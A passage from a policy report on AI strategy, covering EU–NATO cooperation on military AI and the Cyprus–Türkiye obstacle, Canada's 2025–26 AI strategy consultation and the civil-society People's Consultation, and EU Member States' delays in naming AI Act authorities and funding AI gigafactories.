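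Most EU governments also plan their defence through NATO. The alliance works out which forces it needs, divides them into targets for each ally and later reviews the results. *Between the Berlaymont and the Glass Palace* (Ellison and Fiott, 2026) points out that the EU has its own annual defence review but does not set national targets based on EU-wide military plans. A NATO target for drones that can recognise vehicles by themselves would compete with a civilian AI strategy for engineers and chips, so the people drafting the strategy would want to know about it. Some allies invite EU staff to the meetings that set their targets. But NATO classifies its list of main military shortfalls, while the EU publishes its own priorities.

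NATO also leads on military standards, and the EU accepts this. A standard might specify how a French drone sends its position to a Polish air defence unit. If the EU paid for military AI that did not follow these standards, the armies using it would have to pay again to connect it to their other equipment. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, already refers to unclassified NATO standards in its calls for proposals, according to NATO's *Eleventh progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2026).

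NATO needs the EU as well. In 2025 the allies promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, including 1.5 per cent on areas such as cyber defence and infrastructure. Ellison and Fiott think the EU arguably has better tools than NATO for these areas, because it can regulate companies and finance projects.

### NATO's AI strategy and the steps since

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, contains six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can notice when a system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off. No regulator can fine an army for breaking these principles, but because the AI Act exempts purely military systems, they are among the few rules on AI that most of the EU's armed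 forces share.

A Data and AI Review Board is supposed to turn the principles into practice. Its members come from government, academia, the private sector and civil society, a broader mix than in many of the EU's dialogues on AI. It first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard that would show whether a system follows the principles. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated at the end of November 2026, mentions the start of that work but no finished standard.

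The allies revised NATO's AI strategy in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the new version made generative AI a top priority. NATO (2024) announced the revision with only a summary, which listed broad aims such as working more closely with industry and making the allies' AI systems compatible. An EU official without access to the full document therefore learned little on the day of release about what NATO planned to do.

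Since then NATO has concentrated on getting new technology into use. In March 2025 its communications agency bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system uses AI to help commanders make sense of battlefield data. At the summit in The Hague that June, the allies endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan. Under the plan, their armed forces should take up new products within 24 months, which is fast for military procurement but slow for AI.

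At its Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO added a package to help newer suppliers increase production. It now publishes a list of the capabilities its members want to buy, appeals to private investors, and helps companies find factory space through a scheme called the NATO Engine. It has also started a pilot catalogue of ready-to-buy products. These measures cover drones and other technology as well as AI, and each ally still decides what to buy. The public list may be the most useful measure for an EU strategy, because it lets outsiders see some of the demand described in NATO's unpublished planning documents.

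### What EU–NATO cooperation has produced

The leaders of NATO and the EU have signed three joint declarations. The first, in 2016, led to 42 measures, and 32 more followed in 2017. The second, in 2018, reaffirmed the commitment to cooperate, and the third, in January 2023, added "emerging and disruptive technologies", a category that includes AI and quantum computing, to the areas of cooperation.

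Officials carry out most of this work in seven "structured dialogues", regular talks between the two staffs on subjects such as cyber defence, space and the defence industry. According to the eleventh progress report, on the year to May 2026, the dialogue on emerging technologies focused on AI, quantum technologies and innovation, and the staffs also held separate talks on AI. The European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps Member States develop military equipment together, discussed the ethical use of AI with NATO's science organisation.

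The passages on AI describe talks and events, and mention no joint AI system, test or threat assessment. The two staffs write these reports about their own cooperation, so they have every reason to include any concrete result. According to Agence Europe's *EU and NATO continue to make progress in their partnership* (2026), the Council took note of the report in June, when the EU's diplomatic service spoke of "substantial" progress, which seems a generous description of the work on AI.

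Results are easier to find in the related field of autonomous systems. The EDA and NATO developed common terms for these systems, which became NATO recommendation STANREC 4887. It covers the 36 countries that belong to at least one of the two organisations, including both Cyprus and Türkiye. NATO also adapted one of its agreements on drones to match the EDA's three categories of drone operation. The two organisations and the Portuguese navy jointly organise the world's largest exercise for testing unmanned maritime systems.

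Armies need common terms before they can compare test results or write a joint order. If one country calls a drone "autonomous" when it flies a planned route and another only when it selects its own targets, their safety rules will not match. The work was probably possible because no one had to share a secret.

### How the Cyprus dispute limits formal cooperation

Türkiye does not recognise the government of Cyprus and has kept troops in the north of the island since 1974. The dispute affects EU–NATO cooperation in several steps:

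1. In December 2002, before Cyprus joined the EU, NATO and the EU set the terms of their partnership. The EU states that could take part were those that belonged to NATO or to its Partnership for Peace, a programme for non-members, and had a security agreement with the alliance.
2. In March 2003 the two organisations signed an agreement on protecting each other's classified information. NATO (2003) said that it would allow "full and effective consultations". The agreement, which the European Union (2003) published in its Official Journal, is still in force.
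3. Cyprus joined the EU on 1 May 2004 without meeting the conditions. It could meet them by joining the Partnership for Peace, but NATO decides by consensus, so Türkiye can prevent this.
4. Türkiye insists on the original terms, which exclude Cyprus from formal meetings. The EU does not want to hold general meetings without one of its members. Both sides make an exception for EU military operations that use NATO's planning and equipment under the "Berlin Plus" arrangements of 2003.
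5. Classified documents raise the same problem, because sharing them with the EU as a whole would mean sharing them with Cyprus.
6. Cyprus can block Türkiye in return. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The European Union Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP)*, objections from Cyprus and other members stopped the EU from signing an agreement with Türkiye on classified information. Cyprus also held up Türkiye's cooperation with the EDA in 2005.

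The latest progress report shows the effect. The ambassadors who run NATO's day-to-day politics met their EU counterparts on security policy three times that year. The only formal meeting dealt with Operation Althea, the EU's military mission in Bosnia, which is run under Berlin Plus. The other two, on moving troops across Europe and on support for Ukraine, were informal.

Outsiders cannot check all of the rules. A British minister told Parliament in 2003 that the letters completing the framework and most of the documents on applying it were confidential (Hansard, 2003).

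Türkiye and Cyprus each have a grievance that the other would find hard to dismiss. The Turkish ministry, writing before Finland and Sweden joined NATO, complains that the EU promised to involve allies outside the Union in its defence policy and then interpreted that promise narrowly. Politis' *Cyprus EU Presidency Sparks Anxiety Over Europe’s Defence Agenda* reports that the Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, argues that EU defence money should not go to a country occupying part of a Member State. Cypriot officials also say that Türkiye blocks information sharing between NATO and the EDA.

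By contrast, Moldova, which belongs to neither organisation, concluded an arrangement with NATO on protecting classified information on 19 November 2026 (NATO, 2026). Cyprus lacks such an arrangement for political reasons, so improving its document security would not help it get one.

The Centre for European Reform (2026) finds that neither the EU nor Türkiye is willing to take the steps needed to improve relations, so an AI strategy should assume that the obstacle will remain. A bargain is conceivable, because Türkiye wants full access to the EU's defence market, according to EUalive's *Turkey calls for greater European role in NATO*, and the EU wants easier contact with NATO.

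### The workarounds

Carnegie Endowment (2014) wrote that NATO and the EU could not openly discuss security and intelligence. They have been in much more frequent contact since then, with over 340 briefings to each other's committees since 2016, or about three a month. The European Parliamentary Research Service had already observed in *NATO presence and exercises within and outside Europe* (2016) that the two organisations had learned to cooperate informally, for example in Kosovo and the Mediterranean.

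All members of both organisations can attend informal meetings because nobody has to accept the other side's legal position. Staff contacts attract even less attention. The Brussels Times' *EU and NATO deepen military cooperation with new focus on Ukraine aid* reports that the heads of the two military staffs also discussed intelligence-related exchanges at a meeting in 2026.

*National channels* run through the governments that belong to both organisations. France, Germany, Poland and at least four others send the same military representative to both military committees. These governments can therefore compare what they hear in each committee, but the information may never reach the EU's or NATO's own officials.

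The organisations can also work on the same task *in parallel*. They run coordinated crisis exercises, and after the 2016 declaration they produced a first joint intelligence assessment of hybrid threats, which combine methods such as sabotage and disinformation. These arrangements work well for routine business but depend on personal contacts, which a new Commission official working on AI may not have at NATO.

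### A NATO assessment that an EU strategy needs

Suppose NATO completes a secret assessment of how quickly Russia is introducing AI-guided drones. The people drafting an EU AI strategy want to read it because they have to recommend how much computing capacity Europe should reserve for defence.

They could ask NATO for a formal release. NATO would first need the consent of the countries that had supplied the information, and Türkiye could object even if it had supplied none. If everyone agreed, the document would go to a central registry in the Council's secretariat, which Statewatch's *EU cements deal with NATO on exchange of documents* names as the office for NATO secrets given to the EU. Authors with the right clearance could then read it. The agreement also covers the EU's diplomatic service, according to Statewatch's *Security of information agreement between the EU and NATO*.

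A draft for all 27 EU governments would still have to leave out what its writers had read, because Cyprus has no security agreement with NATO. Cyprus also held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2026, so its officials would have chaired many of the meetings on such a draft.

| Route | What the authors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal release | The assessment itself | One ally can stop it, and the authors cannot share it with all 27 governments |
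| National channel | Comments on their draft from a government that has read the assessment | The government cannot hand over the text and may comment selectively |
| Staff talks | A general conversation with NATO analysts | Nothing in writing to cite or check |
| Unclassified summary | A text that everyone can read and quote | NATO may remove the details that matter most |
| Separate EU assessment | A text that the EU controls | It depends on what national services choose to send |

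The best approach is probably to combine the last two and use national channels as a check. The authors would ask NATO for an unclassified summary in the first week, while EU analysts prepared a separate estimate. Governments that had seen the NATO text could then warn the authors if the EU estimate was badly wrong. They might say only that 2029 looked too late for a certain kind of drone, without explaining why, but even that could prevent an expensive mistake.

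If Europe would need the same computing capacity whether the drones arrived in 2028 or 2032, the authors could do without the secret assessment.

### How close the link should be

Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, told members of the European Parliament in January 2026 that anyone who thought Europe could defend itself without the United States should "keep on dreaming". The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, replied that Europeans can and must take charge of their own security. Ellison and Fiott treat this exchange as part of a broader disagreement over whether Europe should build up its defence mainly through NATO or the EU.

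Supporters of a close link can point out that European armies already fight and train with American equipment, and that separate EU systems could be wasteful. Twenty-two allies are working on NATO software for sharing data between command posts, while an EU project aims to build similar software. France, Belgium and Sweden are taking part in both. A spare system can be useful in war, but Ellison and Fiott warn that without coordination the two projects may end up with requirements that don't match.

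Joining NATO's projects does not guarantee access to its members' data. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* finds that allies share surveillance data selectively even with one another. It proposes compulsory technical standards for new surveillance equipment and common cloud systems in which each country keeps ownership of its data. Such systems would suit governments that distrust each other, but the US government might be able to restrict the service if the cloud provider were American.

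That risk, already familiar from the June export ban on Anthropic's models, is the strongest argument for European autonomy. The American security strategy of 2025 was also openly hostile to the EU. The EU diplomatic service's *Annual Progress Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Compass* (EEAS, 2026) presents the EU's common threat assessment and its own satellite intelligence as signs of progress towards acting more independently. Satellites can show a new data centre or an airbase full of drones, but they reveal little about the software inside.

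The two camps disagree more about suppliers than about standards, and an AI strategy can treat these separately. If a European company builds a model that follows NATO's data formats, a European army can use it with or without American systems. The EU could require NATO standards for the military AI it pays for and still reserve part of the money for European suppliers. This would cost more than buying finished American products, at least at first, and the strategy should specify how much more the EU is willing to pay.

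The difficulty for Austria, Ireland and Malta is that they would help pay, through the EU budget, for systems designed around the plans of an alliance they have not joined. Officials in Vienna and Dublin say that neutrality does not prevent practical cooperation, and both countries already work with NATO as partners. All three could accept a common vocabulary for drones more easily than an EU strategy that took its defence priorities from NATO. The unanimity rule in security policy would let any of them block a formal decision to adopt such a strategy.

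Cyprus differs because its problem is with one NATO member rather than with alliances in general. Cyprus Mail's *What a changing Nato means for Cyprus* (2026) predicts that Cyprus will face difficult choices as Europeans take over more of NATO's work from the United States. The more the EU relies on NATO for defence planning, the more decisions that affect Cyprus will begin in meetings it cannot attend. An EU strategy could reduce this disadvantage with an unclassified annex containing every NATO requirement it uses, which Cypriot ministers could read and challenge before the Council decides.

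## Canada's AI strategy consultation and the parallel one run by civil society

Canada's federal government can adopt an AI strategy alone, although it needs the provinces' cooperation on schools and hospitals. It does not face the vetoes that complicate cooperation between the EU and NATO, but it still had to decide whom to listen to. When it consulted the public in October 2025, more than 160 civil society organisations and experts objected to the process, and some of them organised their own consultation.

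### The task force and the 30-day sprint

Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced the consultation on 26 September 2025. The public could answer an online questionnaire from 1 to 31 October, while task force members consulted their professional networks and wrote recommendations. The Government of Canada (2025) called this a "national sprint" and named 26 task force members. It later added a researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) and a student. The next table groups all 28 members by their main post.

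| Main post | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 12 |
| Business associations and start-up programmes | 3 |
| Universities and their research centres | 7 |
| Non-profit bodies and think tanks | 4 |
| Trade unions | 1 |
| Students | 1 |

Business therefore had 15 of the 28 seats. The categories are rough, since one professor also founded a start-up programme. But nobody on the list came from a consumer, privacy or human-rights organisation. The four members who advised on safe AI and public trust included the chief AI officer of Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of large language models.

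The questionnaire had 26 questions on eight themes. Ten questions dealt with adopting AI, commercialising it and helping Canadian companies grow, and three with safe AI and public trust. One question was what support would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium". No question covered job losses, the energy that data centres use, artists' copyright or whether some uses of AI should be off limits.

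More than 11,300 people and organisations responded to Canada's AI strategy consultation, the largest ever held by the responsible ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). They gave about 64,600 answers, or roughly six each, so most respondents skipped most of the questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), 83 per cent replied as individuals. Business representatives made up 19 per cent of respondents, academics and researchers 13 per cent, and privacy advocates and lawyers 2 per cent.

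Most respondents did not state their sector or age, which limits what is known about them. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* reports that 35 per cent came from the technology sector but does not mention that only 1,860 respondents named a sector. The 35 per cent is therefore 645 people, or less than 6 per cent of everyone who replied. Of the 3,146 who gave their age, 116 were between 18 and 24. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population but accounted for under 8 per cent of those who gave a location.

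### How AI models summarised the answers

ISED ran the answers through survey software that picks out keywords and sentiment, and then through four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models cleaned up the text and assigned each answer to themes and subthemes. Officials checked the results at several stages and aimed to have at least 90 per cent of the answers in the right category. ISED then wrote its summary from the models' output, copying some passages directly.

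A 90 per cent success rate could still leave about 6,500 answers in the wrong category. Unusual answers are probably harder to classify, which would make the errors more serious than if they were random. If a nurse wrote that an AI tool spots sick patients early and that her hospital has used it to justify cutting night staff, a model could file her answer under the benefits of AI in health care and miss the complaint. ISED says it consulted outside researchers, who suggested a way to look for significant minority opinions, but it did not publish how it measured success.

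The bigger weakness is that the summary contains almost no numbers on what people thought. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article in the Canadian technology news outlet BetaKit, gives the example of ISED's statement that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract talent. It is not clear which respondents held this view, or how many. Law professor Michael Geist made a similar objection in the title of his article, *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026).

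ISED published the individual answers, so others could check its summary. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and about harms in 34.6 per cent. Environmental harms came up in 27 per cent and productivity in 21 per cent. "Ethics" and related words were more common than "industry" or "investment". The count is crude, because a person who wants less investment in AI also uses the word "investment", but it shows that concern about harm was about as common as interest in growth. Readers could not have learned this from ISED's summary.

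ISED argues that the models saved months. But ten people reading one answer a minute could have read all 64,600 in about three weeks, or in six weeks at two minutes each. Sorting the answers and writing them up would have taken longer, though ISED needed three months even with the models. The case for using them on the task force's 32 reports is weaker still. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* reports that the members agreed on Canada's problems but proposed varied and sometimes conflicting solutions, while ISED's summary mostly describes common themes.

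Machine sorting can be a reasonable first step if the ministry publishes the number of answers under each theme, the instructions it gave the models and the results of a test by outsiders. It should also avoid models from companies with a stake in the outcome. ISED used Cohere's model to help sort the answers, while a Cohere executive sat on the task force and the published strategy presents the company as a national asset. ISED used three other models and could have left Cohere's out, though there is no evidence that the company's stake distorted the summary.

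### What civil society organisations objected to

The critics argued in an open letter to the government in October 2025 that the 30-day consultation was too short, that industry dominated the task force and that the questions favoured economic benefits. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) added that AI, not public officials, was now assessing the replies. The letter had 275 signatories by March 2026.

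The complaint about time looks stronger in hindsight. Solomon's office had planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025, but it came out on 4 June 2026, 216 days after the questionnaire closed. The government could have given people two more months without delaying the strategy. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the public got no extension, although the task force's reports did not appear until February. She argues that short deadlines favour those with time and resources. An earlier consultation, on the federal public service's use of AI, had run from May to October 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*.

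The task force's membership and the consultation questions support the other two objections, though the government had a reason for its emphasis. Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI, and ministers wanted to raise that figure, so it was natural to ask businesses what was stopping them. But the government also wanted the results to show what Canadians thought about AI in general, and the questions were too narrow for that. OpenMedia, a digital-rights group, complained in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the government had asked almost nothing about harms and risks.

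### The People's Consultation on AI

The critics' own consultation opened in January 2026. An informal working group ran it, with support from organisations such as the CCLA and the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto that studies digital surveillance. Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the lab, explained the purpose in its *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026). The people "hardest hit often see the future first", she said, "but are the last to be heard".

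Anyone could send a submission in any form. The organisers provided background material and optional questions for people with different levels of knowledge. They also wrote a guide for "micro-consultations", in which people met at work, at school or in a community group and sent a joint reply. The deadline moved from 15 March to 23 March, giving participants about eight weeks.

The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions, which the organisers published and sent to the prime minister, Mark Carney, and two other ministers on 30 March. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that several warned of job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human-rights assessments of AI in the public sector, and transparency about its use in immigration, policing and national security. One micro-consultation suggested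 taxing companies that benefit from AI. Several submissions cited a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Before the attack, OpenAI had deactivated the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent content but had not told the police.

The organisers did not tally the replies or rank the demands, so the "findings" are a collection of views. Marita (2026), who helped with one of the 12 micro-consultations, looked through some of the submissions and told her group's mailing list that many dealt with the same issues of regulation, privacy, copyright and the environment. She saw little about subjects such as how to work well with AI agents.

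The signatories said in their covering letter that they had stayed out of the government's sprint partly in protest and partly for lack of capacity. As a result, their views are missing from the public dataset that journalists and researchers now use, and the 65 submissions reached ministers five months after the official questionnaire had closed. Groups unhappy with the EU's code of practice mostly stayed in the process and complained, so their objections reached the people drafting it.

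### The government's reply and the published strategy

A ministry spokesperson said in January that the questionnaire was only one part of a broader effort that included roundtables and informal talks with civil society and unions. The news site CreatiAI (2026) reported that officials promised to review all input carefully, including the People's Consultation. Solomon's office later told BetaKit that it was still strengthening contacts with underrepresented groups, but did not explain how ISED had weighted the replies.

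Carney launched the strategy, "AI for All", in June. Solomon writes in his foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the strategy reflects the voices of more than 11,000 respondents, the task force, Indigenous leaders, and labour and environmental groups, among others. He does not mention the People's Consultation. Three of the strategy's measures can be compared with what each group asked for.

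| Measure | Task force | Public replies | People's Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$700 million more for smaller firms' access to computing power, and a public supercomputer | More computing capacity under Canadian control | The same, with limits on energy and water use | Concern about the environment |
| A "Trusted AI" certificate for products | Trust labels and independent audits | Certification based on risk, independent audits and penalties | Compulsory human-rights assessments in the public sector |
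| Up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements, and monitoring of AI's effect on work | Training and closer links between universities and companies | Training, and AI that supports workers instead of replacing them | Protection against job and income losses; a tax on companies that gain from AI |

The task force wanted the computing money, but so did many members of the public, so the funding doesn't prove that industry got its way. Respondents had also proposed a public investment fund for Canadian technology, and the strategy contains one worth C$500 million. The certificate partly meets the calls for oversight, but the government has not said that it will be compulsory or what will happen to products that fail. The strategy does not include the assessments or the tax, the two demands in the table that came only from the People's Consultation.

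BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) notes that the government promised new privacy and online-safety laws without describing them. Canada had no enforceable AI law, because a previous bill had lapsed in early 2025. The AI Safety Institute will receive C$50 million, about 2 per cent of the strategy's C$2.3 billion. Seven weeks after the launch, the Government of Canada (2026) opened another public consultation, on AI transparency, which gives civil society organisations a second chance to influence one of the subjects they care about most.

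A government that gives a union a seat on its task force gains the union's knowledge but can't assume its support. CUPE, whose researcher was one of the task force's 28 members, criticised the strategy for protecting workers too little, according to Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy with plans for supercomputer*.

### Why civil society matters

Many people affected by AI are not affected as workers or business owners. A refugee whose application is checked automatically has no union or trade association to speak for her on this, and she is unlikely to fill in a government questionnaire about commercialising AI. An organisation that deals with hundreds of such applications can notice patterns that no single applicant would.

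These organisations also look for harms that companies have little reason to report. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group says in its submission (ICLMG, 2026) that it has documented the use of AI in surveillance and in profiling individuals. A company that sells profiling software to the police is unlikely to publish a list of the people it wrongly flagged. Regulators could demand such a list, but they would first need some sign that people were being wrongly flagged.

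The third reason is consent. ISED calls trust the "north star" of its strategy and cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI. If the organisations that people rely on for warnings about privacy or discrimination say the process was unfair, a government certificate for "trusted" AI will convince fewer people. But the government cannot make every decision depend on their consent, because some of them will oppose uses of AI that most voters want.

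### Whom these organisations represent

Nobody elected the leaders of these organisations or the members of the task force. But a company executive at least knows the company's plans, while a campaigner who claims to speak for "the public" may know only the views of other campaigners. Sixty-five submissions are also very few compared with 11,300 replies.

The numbers understate the groups' reach, since one submission can represent many people. ICLMG's *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the monitoring group as a coalition of 45 organisations, including unions, faith groups and immigrant associations. Even so, a member of one of those unions may never have heard of the coalition's position on AI. A government can reasonably ask each organisation how it reached its view and whether its members discussed it.

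The official consultation is a better test of whether others shared the organisations' concerns, because many of the critics boycotted it. Large numbers of its respondents still raised privacy, bias, job losses and environmental damage, so the organisations were evidently not speaking only for themselves on these subjects. They also cared about economic growth, which accounts of the People's Consultation hardly mention. Because both consultations were open, neither set of replies is a reliable sample of the population.

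Dependence on a few funders is a more serious problem. If one foundation pays for most of the digital-rights groups in a country, ten submissions may reflect one set of priorities, and a group may avoid criticising a company that its funder has invested in. Governments should ask all participants, including think tanks and academics, to name their main funders and the amounts. They should not exclude groups with few funders, because people who are poor or new to a country can rarely finance an organisation themselves. Companies on a task force often have a larger and more direct financial interest in the result than these groups do.

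### Citizens' assemblies as an alternative

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems by choosing its members at random. The organisers invite many people and draw the final group from those who accept, so that it resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts with different views, discuss the subject over several days and agree on recommendations. Lobby groups can give evidence but cannot fill the assembly with their supporters.

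In autumn 2023, when the British government was hosting an international AI safety summit, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together a panel of 11 randomly selected people, who attended public events around the summit and questioned the speakers. The panel recommended a global body in which citizens would work with experts and governments, training for workers whose jobs change, and a lasting role for the public in decisions on AI. It was too small to represent the country, and because it had no official mandate, ministers did not have to respond.

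Belgium's government organised a larger panel of 60 randomly selected people, who met over three weekends in early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council. The members discussed what the EU should do about AI, but the European Parliament adopted the AI Act before the panel finished.

An assembly is good at questions of values, such as whether a hospital may use AI to decide who is treated first. It is less likely to discover a harm that none of its members or witnesses knows about, and it normally dissolves after reporting, so it cannot check what the government does next. It also depends on its organisers to choose the question and the experts. Civil society organisations could help with each of these weaknesses by giving evidence, reviewing the list of experts and following up on the recommendations.

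Canada had time to hold an assembly as well as the sprint. The strategy was launched seven months after the sprint ended, which left ample time for four weekends of meetings. An assembly could have started with the 64,600 answers and examined the conflict that ISED's summary left unresolved, between people who wanted faster growth and people who feared the harm it might do.

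## Member States: late AI Act authorities, delayed gigafactories and the Dublin summit

The EU needs 27 governments to carry out what they have agreed, whereas Canada's government could start spending on its AI strategy soon after ministers approved it. Many EU governments are late on AI. By November 2026, 16 had not formally named the authorities that enforce the AI Act in their countries, and a €30 billion data-centre programme was waiting for national budgets.

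### The Coordinated Plan on AI

The Commission and the Member States launched the Coordinated Plan on AI in 2018 and revised it in 2021. Governments promised to invest more and align their policies, and the 2018 version encouraged each to have a national strategy by mid-2019. The main target is at least €20 billion a year in public and private investment by 2030. The plan is not legally binding.

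The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, is based on a survey that all 27 governments answered and interviews with 23. By December 2024, more than five years after the target date, 24 countries had adopted a strategy and three were still working on one. Only 12 had given their strategy its own budget. The others paid for AI through individual ministries or general digital programmes, which makes the spending hard to identify or compare.

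The review found little structured cooperation across borders, because each country mostly follows its domestic priorities. The exceptions were cloud computing, supercomputers and some health projects, such as a shared collection of genome data. Few countries could build these alone, which probably explains why they cooperated.

More than half of the governments said they had evaluated their strategies, but few had published the results, so a trade union trying to compare retraining promises across the EU would struggle to find the evidence. Governments supplied much of the information and checked the notes on their own countries, so the review is unlikely to be too harsh. They also complained that the plan set worthwhile goals but gave too little practical guidance on reaching them.

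The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, was more critical in a special report of May 2024. It found that the Commission's coordination with Member States had achieved little because the Commission lacked the information and the means to steer them. It also criticised the investment targets, which had not changed since 2018. The OECD recommends common indicators for all 27 countries, which would give the Commission better information but no more power to act on it.

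### Who supervises what under the AI Act

The AI Act, unlike the plan, is binding, but the EU relies on national governments to enforce much of it. Each government must name at least one *market surveillance authority*, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and at least one *notifying authority*, which oversees the bodies that certify them. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, as Help Net Security explains. If a Polish insurer set its prices with a system built on an OpenAI model, a Polish authority would check the system and the AI Office would check the model.

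The AI Board is supposed to ensure that the 27 member states apply the AI Act consistently. Each government sends one representative, and one of them chairs the meetings. The AI Office attends without a vote. The Board can share expertise and issue recommendations, but it cannot overrule a national authority or make a government appoint one.

Industry and civil society are represented on the Advisory Forum, which must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. Forum members can attend the Board's working groups only as invited observers. They can tell the Commission and the Board that a rule is unclear, but a company or campaigner usually has to take a complaint about a particular AI system to a national authority.

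### Sixteen governments without a confirmed authority

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI Act authorities. That May, *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* (Kroet, 2025) had warned of delays. A month after the deadline, only seven countries were on the Commission's official list, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). Belgium, France, Germany and Italy were among those missing.

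Politico reported on 9 November 2026 that 16 countries were still late in choosing their AI Act authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had made no choice, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, which carried the report. The other ten had made a provisional choice that still needed formal approval, and the Commission confirmed this. That leaves 11 countries with an authority in place, only four more than 14 months earlier, if both counts used the same criteria.

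The ten are in a better position than the six because a provisional authority can hire staff and answer companies' questions, although a company it tried to fine might challenge its legal powers. Estonia is presumably one of the ten. Its minister for digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, said the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Estonia elects that parliament in March 2027, 19 months after the deadline.

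Some governments lack money and specialists. PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing AI experts to companies that pay far more. But a government that is short of engineers can still decide which office will employ them.

Legal uncertainty is a better excuse. Pakosta attributes part of Estonia's delay to the EU's decision to amend its AI rules in the meantime. The Commission missed its deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, and the bodies writing the technical standards missed theirs, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. In June 2025 Virkkunen did not rule out postponing parts of the Act. The EU has since moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027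 and August 2028, so governments that had expected a delay were right.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that 31 digital-rights groups warned the Commission in September 2025 that every further delay could weaken people's protection. The groups pointed to Hungary, which had passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events. Legal experts say the Act prohibits this use.

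A ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Suppose a student in Croatia finds such images of herself, made with a small developer's app. Three weeks before the ban began, Croatia had not named an authority to receive her complaint. She could go to court, which costs money. She could use the AI Office's complaint tool only if the app falls within the Office's remit, and it probably doesn't.

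### France and Spain

France chose to divide the work among existing regulators. The DGCCRF, which covers consumer protection, fair trading and product safety, will coordinate them and act as France's single point of contact, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog. PEReN and ANSSI, two of the bodies that make up INESIA, will lend the regulators technical expertise. Spain created a new agency, AESIA, to supervise AI. In September 2025, Spain was one of the seven countries on the Commission's list, but France was not.

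The French approach uses what regulators already know. A banking supervisor has inspected loan decisions for years and only needs to learn how AI changes them. But every regulator needs some staff who understand AI, and two regulators may interpret the same article differently. A company that sells one system to banks, schools and hospitals may have to explain it to several regulators. France also needed legislation to give so many bodies new powers, which takes time.

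A single agency is easier to find and can put its few specialists in one team, but Spain had to build that team from nothing. An engineer who can test a model may know little about how a hospital ward works, so AESIA still depends on other regulators for that knowledge. The centralised model also involves coordination because Spain's draft law of March 2025 left some biometric systems to the data protection agency and credit scoring by banks to the central bank.

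Both choices are expensive because the AI Act requires authorities to have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a commentary critical of the Act, questions whether smaller places can find such people. A single agency is probably better for a small country, which may be able to afford only one good team. France loses less by spreading the work across its regulators because they are strong and have two technical bodies to support them.

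### The gigafactory call and its missing budgets

Governments have also been slow to fund projects they support. In February 2025, the Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running advanced models. An informal call drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*.

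The formal call opened on 30 July 2026. Up to seven projects can share as much as €10 billion of public money, which the Commission hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen governments agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that participating governments must match the EU's contribution. The next table shows how the total is calculated from the maximum EU grant for each project.

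| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four smaller projects | 4 × €100 million = €0.4 billion | 4 × €400 million = €1.6 billion |
| Up to three larger projects | 3 × €200 million = €0.6 billion | 3 × €800 million = €2.4 billion |
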